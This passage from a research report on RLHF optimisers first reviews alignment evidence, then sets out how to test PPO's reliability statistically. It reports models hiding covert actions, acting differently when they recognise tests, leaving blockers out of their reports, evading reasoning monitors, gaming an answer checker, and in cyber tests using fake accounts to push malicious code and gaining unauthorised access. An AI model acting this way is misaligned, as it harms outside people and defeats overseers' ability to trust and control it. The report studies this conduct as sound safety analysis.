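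In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained o3 to read and reason about written rules against covert action before it acted. When they tested it in situations unlike those in training, covert actions, such as withholding relevant information or quietly breaking a rule, fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%.

Training good behaviour in one domain may also improve behaviour in others. OpenAI described training a model to behave beneficially only in conversations about health, in posts reproduced by Sulat, a site listing AI models. The model also improved on tests of deception, reward hacking and other misalignment unrelated to health. OpenAI calls this an early step, and calls its evidence on resistance to later harmful training preliminary. The transfer isn't surprising if bad behaviour can also spread from a narrow set of tasks, as MacDiarmid and colleagues saw when learning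 to cheat on code made a model behave worse in general.

The o3 result is hard to interpret because, after the training, the model more often recognised that it was in a test, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured rate is 5%. If training raises recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to 1%, though its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. Some of o3's fall from 13% to 0.4% was probably real, but we can't tell how much from these measurements.

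### The evidence from late 2026

Models' ability to recognise tests has since become a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

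A report that leaves out a missing file looks more complete than one that mentions it. If graders reward reports that look complete, this behaviour would be related to what Wen and colleagues found, but OpenAI hasn't identified the cause. The repair used extra instructions to change the behaviour in one product, rather than training a disposition that holds wherever people use the model.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading while the stakes rise. That worry is reasonable, but similar scores could also mean that behaviour has not changed, and the tests can no longer distinguish well between these two possibilities.

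Real incidents avoid this problem, at least when the model doesn't recognise that its actions have real effects, or recognises it and acts no differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

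Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the developer, Anthropic, and a government institute, AISI, disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The o3 experiment has the same ambiguity.

Such incidents are rare across a company's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe. In most of those transcripts, the model had little chance to do anything comparable, so four in 481 million is weaker evidence of its disposition than nine in 43 is of its conduct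 under pressure.

In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Training a model to be careful when its actions are real won't prevent harm if the model is wrong about which actions are real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults seem more likely to come from training on tasks with a clear goal than from learning from human preferences, though Anthropic's diagnosis doesn't establish this. Switching between PPO and GRPO wouldn't obviously address either fault.

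Anthropic's formal safety case for its models is also weaker for misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the kind that remained after chat-only RLHF in the 2025 experiment. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe misalignment across all contexts is "very unlikely". For context-dependent misalignment, it claims that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

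METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

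The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Declining to credit alignment training is also different from finding that it fails, since a model could be well aligned without anyone being able to prove it. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capabilities among its reasons for accepting that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk. A year later, models were much stronger, and the evidence about training still wasn't good enough to replace that reason.

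## What evidence would decide between the views

Each side can explain away most of the results so far. PPO's defenders can blame its failures on bad tuning, and critics can dismiss its successes because the models were too small or the responses too short. A new experiment will persuade both sides only if they agree beforehand on what would count as failure.

They also need to agree on the measure, because different measures can favour different methods. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, compares several ways to stabilise a mixture-of-experts model. One had the highest accuracy on held-out problems after 40 steps, while another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have justified either method.

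### Results that would count against each view

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| PPO is reliable once tuned | With its settings frozen, PPO fails in more than 5% of runs, or it needs retuning for larger models or longer responses |
| PPO is fragile at scale | PPO's failure rate stays below 5% as models and responses grow, or rises no faster than that of simpler methods |
| PPO is needlessly complex | With equal compute, people prefer PPO's responses to those of the best simpler method at least 55% of the time |
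| The reward model sets the limit | Changing the optimiser affects quality as much as improving the reward model does |

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. A 5% failure rate might be fine for a university project but too high for a run that costs millions of dollars. More than one view could also be right, since PPO might be both reliable and needlessly complex.

An inconclusive result would not support the claim that PPO is needlessly complex. If PPO's responses won 51% of comparisons with a margin of error of 6 points, its true win rate could be as high as 57%, above the 55% threshold. To show that the value model is unnecessary, the whole range within the margin of error has to fall below 55%. That takes at least 1,000 human comparisons, even if every training run gives the same result.

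### A comparison that could decide

The experiment would compare full PPO, RLOO and online DPO. All three would start from the same SFT model, use the same reward model and prompts, and get the same number of GPU-hours. PPO would use some of those hours to train its value model, so the other two could sample more responses.

Each method would also get the same compute for tuning on the smallest model. Ideally, the tuning would be done twice, with enough compute for perhaps 5 trial runs and then for 50. PPO has more settings to get right, so it might lose after 5 trials and win after 50. That result would explain much of the disagreement between Ahmadian and colleagues, who tuned PPO lightly, and Xu and colleagues, who tuned it thoroughly. It would also mean that a small team and a large company should choose different defaults.

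The researchers would then keep the settings fixed while increasing model size and response length, for example from 1 to 70 billion parameters and from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They should vary size and length separately, because many existing studies of long responses also changed the task and the kind of reward.

A fair test would freeze the rule for scaling the settings, rather than every number, and count any adjustment that the rule didn't predict as retuning. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that, with GRPO, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size kept the learning curves nearly the same for batches of 64 to 1,024. Its baseline was a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ at a batch size of 128, so the rule gives $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at 512. Keeping the learning rate fixed slowed learning in larger batches. Pretraining has similar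 rules for model size, but *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings do not carry over to longer training without adjustment.

Tests on larger models are essential because a method that does badly on small models can do best on larger ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, was the worst of five offline methods on grade-school maths at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) but the best at 7 billion (85.8%). Much of the reversal seems to come from how well the models formatted their answers, and the study has no PPO results.

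The comparison should include at least two families of models, because the starting model matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

For the final measure, people who did not supply the training comparisons would judge the responses without knowing which method produced them. They would need enough time to check the answers, since Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. They should judge several checkpoints from each run, to distinguish a method with a low peak from one that peaks early and then declines. The researchers should decide beforehand which checkpoint counts as the result. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trained agents to do machine learning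 work, always used the last checkpoint in its repeated runs.

Finally, the models would face situations that training did not cover, such as questions from a user with strong opinions, or long tasks with tools where cheating gives an advantage. Existing comparisons provide little evidence on whether the optimiser affects such behaviour. In Li's runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the methods differed by 19.3 points on the maths they had trained on but by only 0.47 points on three general benchmarks. That suggests the choice of method matters little outside the training task, but the benchmarks measured ability rather than behaviour.

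### Separating the optimiser from the reward model

When a PPO run produces a bad model, either PPO or the reward model could be to blame. A crossed design can separate them by training every optimiser against every reward model. Suppose researchers trained a weak reward model on few comparisons and a strong one on many, and people then compared the trained policies with the SFT model. The win rates might be:

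| | Weak reward model | Strong reward model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55% | 70% | 62.5% |
| RLOO | 57% | 68% | 62.5% |
| Average | 56% | 69% | |

In this invented example, the better reward model adds 13 points on average and switching optimisers adds none. But PPO gains 15 points from the better reward model, while RLOO gains only 11. This 4-point difference is called an interaction, and it isn't visible in the averages. Goodhart's law predicts this if PPO is the stronger optimiser, because PPO would make better use of a good reward and exploit the mistakes of a bad one more thoroughly. The best optimiser would then depend on the quality of the reward model.

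An interaction takes four times as many runs to detect as an equally large average difference between optimisers, because its standard error is twice as large when each cell has the same number of runs.

The design also needs several reward models of each quality, trained with different seeds, because a single one might have an unusual flaw. In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues trained a new SFT model, reward model and PPO policy for each seed, so nobody can tell from the results alone which of the three made two of the smallest policies go wrong. Researchers could investigate by repeating PPO several times with one of those reward models, then running it with the others. The reward model would be the likely cause if nearly every run with it failed, while PPO's own randomness would be a better explanation if failures were scattered across all the reward models.

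The closest existing study is the seventeen-algorithm benchmark by Spangher and colleagues, which used a learned reward model and a rule-based reward. But its models were small, and it used another model for the final evaluation. Wang and colleagues tried their changed reward only with GRPO, so they couldn't measure whether its effect depends on the algorithm.

### How many clean runs prove reliability

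If a method fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A method that fails half the time could still produce four clean runs in a row. VAPO's three successful runs don't rule out a failure rate of 60%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs with one. Seven or more failures in 59 runs would be good evidence that the rate is above 5%, while one to six would leave the question open. Comparing two methods takes even more runs. If PPO failed 20% of the time and RLOO 5%, researchers would need more than 70 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

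These figures assume that the runs are independent, which researchers should check. At first, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with all three of Li's seeds. The software had never passed the seed to the code that shuffles the data, so the three runs were identical. With the fault fixed, the scores differed and averaged 49.1%.

They also assume that someone would notice a failure. A crash is easy to see because the text turns to nonsense or the reward plunges, but silent overoptimisation is easy to miss, as the two bad policies in Huang and colleagues' reproduction showed. Verma saw something similar in a search agent whose reward stayed at about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

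Silent failures may also appear only in larger runs. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes an attempt to reward a model for setting up problems correctly. The reward had little effect at a twelfth of the full scale. At full scale, the model learned to add the units that the answer checker required, which produced an apparent gain of 99% without any real improvement.

If a team's checks catch only half of all failures, 59 runs without a detected failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 10%, not 5%. The experiment therefore needs to count poor quality as failure, for example when people like the final model less than the SFT model, or when its win rate has dropped more than 10 points from its peak. A run the team stops early should also count as a failure unless it met a stopping rule set in advance.

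### Comparing average quality

Researchers who train simulated robots learned years ago to distrust results from only a few runs. Henderson and colleagues tested PPO and similar algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Every paper they reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

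*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in simulated environments, used 20 seeds for each task. On average, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% wide with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. The ranking of the methods was still unclear with three seeds.

For language models, the number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between them. Verma uses a standard formula for the number of runs per method:

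$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between the methods and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across training runs. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Verma's experiments $\sigma$ was about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference would take 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 99. Many published improvements are about 2 points and come from one run.

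Other teams have seen much less variation. *MLToolBench* reports a standard deviation of 1.0 points over three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of about half a point or less on programming problems at 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four runs would be enough to detect a 2-point difference.

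This suggests that tests could be affordable, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. If scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value as high as 6.3, which would require about 155 runs. The tasks also had checkable results, and learned rewards may lead to more variation. The comparison should begin with ten or more runs of each method at the smallest size, just to measure $\sigma$.

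Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend better ways to summarise a small number of runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). One is the stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing runs within each task and uses the variation in the overall score to calculate a confidence interval. But they found that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs.

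They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It gives a steadier estimate of typical performance but doesn't measure reliability. If 4 of 20 runs on a task collapse, it discards all four, so researchers should report the number of failures separately.

Evaluation also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. On small maths tests, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. In a human evaluation with 200 comparisons per model, the margin of error is about 7 points. More questions or comparisons reduce this noise, but they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

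Testing many methods also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, using five seeds each. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher, with a p-value of 0.013, which is normally significant. Correcting for 19 comparisons lowers the threshold to $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$, and no variant was significantly better. Researchers should therefore specify the main experiment's few most important comparisons in advance.

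### Predicting large runs from small ones

Large runs would need fewer repeats if small ones predicted them well. Khatri and colleagues repeated their ScaleRL recipe three times and found that the fitted performance ceiling varied by at most 0.015, so they treat differences of more than 0.02 as meaningful. The prediction depends heavily on the type of curve fitted, though. A power law fitted to the first half of their longest run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the run levelled off at about 65%.

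An S-shaped curve that only rises can't predict a collapse, so it is the wrong shape for RLHF, where true quality can peak and then fall. Forecasting RLHF would require a curve that can turn down, like the ones Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores. Fitting that curve would require human judgements collected after quality had peaked in some smaller runs.

The forecasts also cover only performance on problems like those in training. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves in several domains and found that the curves' accuracy depended on the training data and the kind of task. Small runs can help researchers choose which settings to test on larger models, but they can't yet replace those tests.

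### What the tests would cost

Giving every part of the full experiment enough runs would be expensive. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run in one set of comparisons. Running three methods 59 times each at that length would take 2.8 million GPU-hours, seven times the compute of their whole study. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price Li assumed, that is about $8.5 million, excluding pay for human judges. By contrast, Li's roughly 240 runs on small models took 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705.

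A practical version would use perhaps 60 runs per method on the smallest model, 10 on a mid-sized one and 3 to 5 on the largest. The researchers could first test the design with a gold reward model in place of human judges, and pay for human judgements only once the design works.

This plan gives the least information about the largest models, which most concern critics who call PPO fragile. Three runs without a failure at the largest size would still leave a failure rate as high as 63% possible. The researchers could combine the runs from all sizes, but that assumes failures are equally common at every size, which the two sides dispute. They could learn more from each large run by recording measures such as KL divergence and response length throughout. If these stayed as steady as in the successful small runs, that would be some evidence of stability, though weaker than a count of failures.

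### Failures that nobody publishes

The companies that train the largest models probably already have much of the missing evidence. They have run reinforcement learning many times, but outsiders rarely learn how many runs failed. Verma describes the published record as "by construction, the small fraction of runs that worked".

Selective publication can make an unreliable method look safe. Suppose PPO fails 20% of the time and 20 teams each run it with four seeds. The chance that all four succeed is $0.8^4$, or 41%, so about eight teams will have a perfect record. If only those eight publish, readers will see 32 successes and no failures, and will calculate an upper bound of 9% on a failure rate that is 20%.

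Companies could report how many of their training runs failed while revealing very little about their methods, which they have understandable reasons to keep secret. For each released model, a company could say whether it used a value model, how many full-scale runs it started, and how many crashed, went back to an earlier checkpoint or were abandoned. It could also report any run in which the reward rose while human ratings fell. Ten companies reporting six runs each would provide 60 runs, just over the 59 needed for the 5% bound, although differences between their methods would make the total harder to interpret.

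Academic teams can go further with almost no extra work. Huang and colleagues released the trained models and training logs for every seed and model size, including the two that failed, so anyone can examine what went wrong. A team that can't release its models could still publish the reward, KL divergence and response length curves from every run.

If reporting were voluntary, companies with good records would still be more likely to report, and a company could leave out an embarrassing run by calling it a pilot. Runs would be harder to omit if companies registered each full-scale run before starting it. Computing clusters already log every job, so an outside auditor could check the reported number of runs against those logs without seeing the model, the data or the code.
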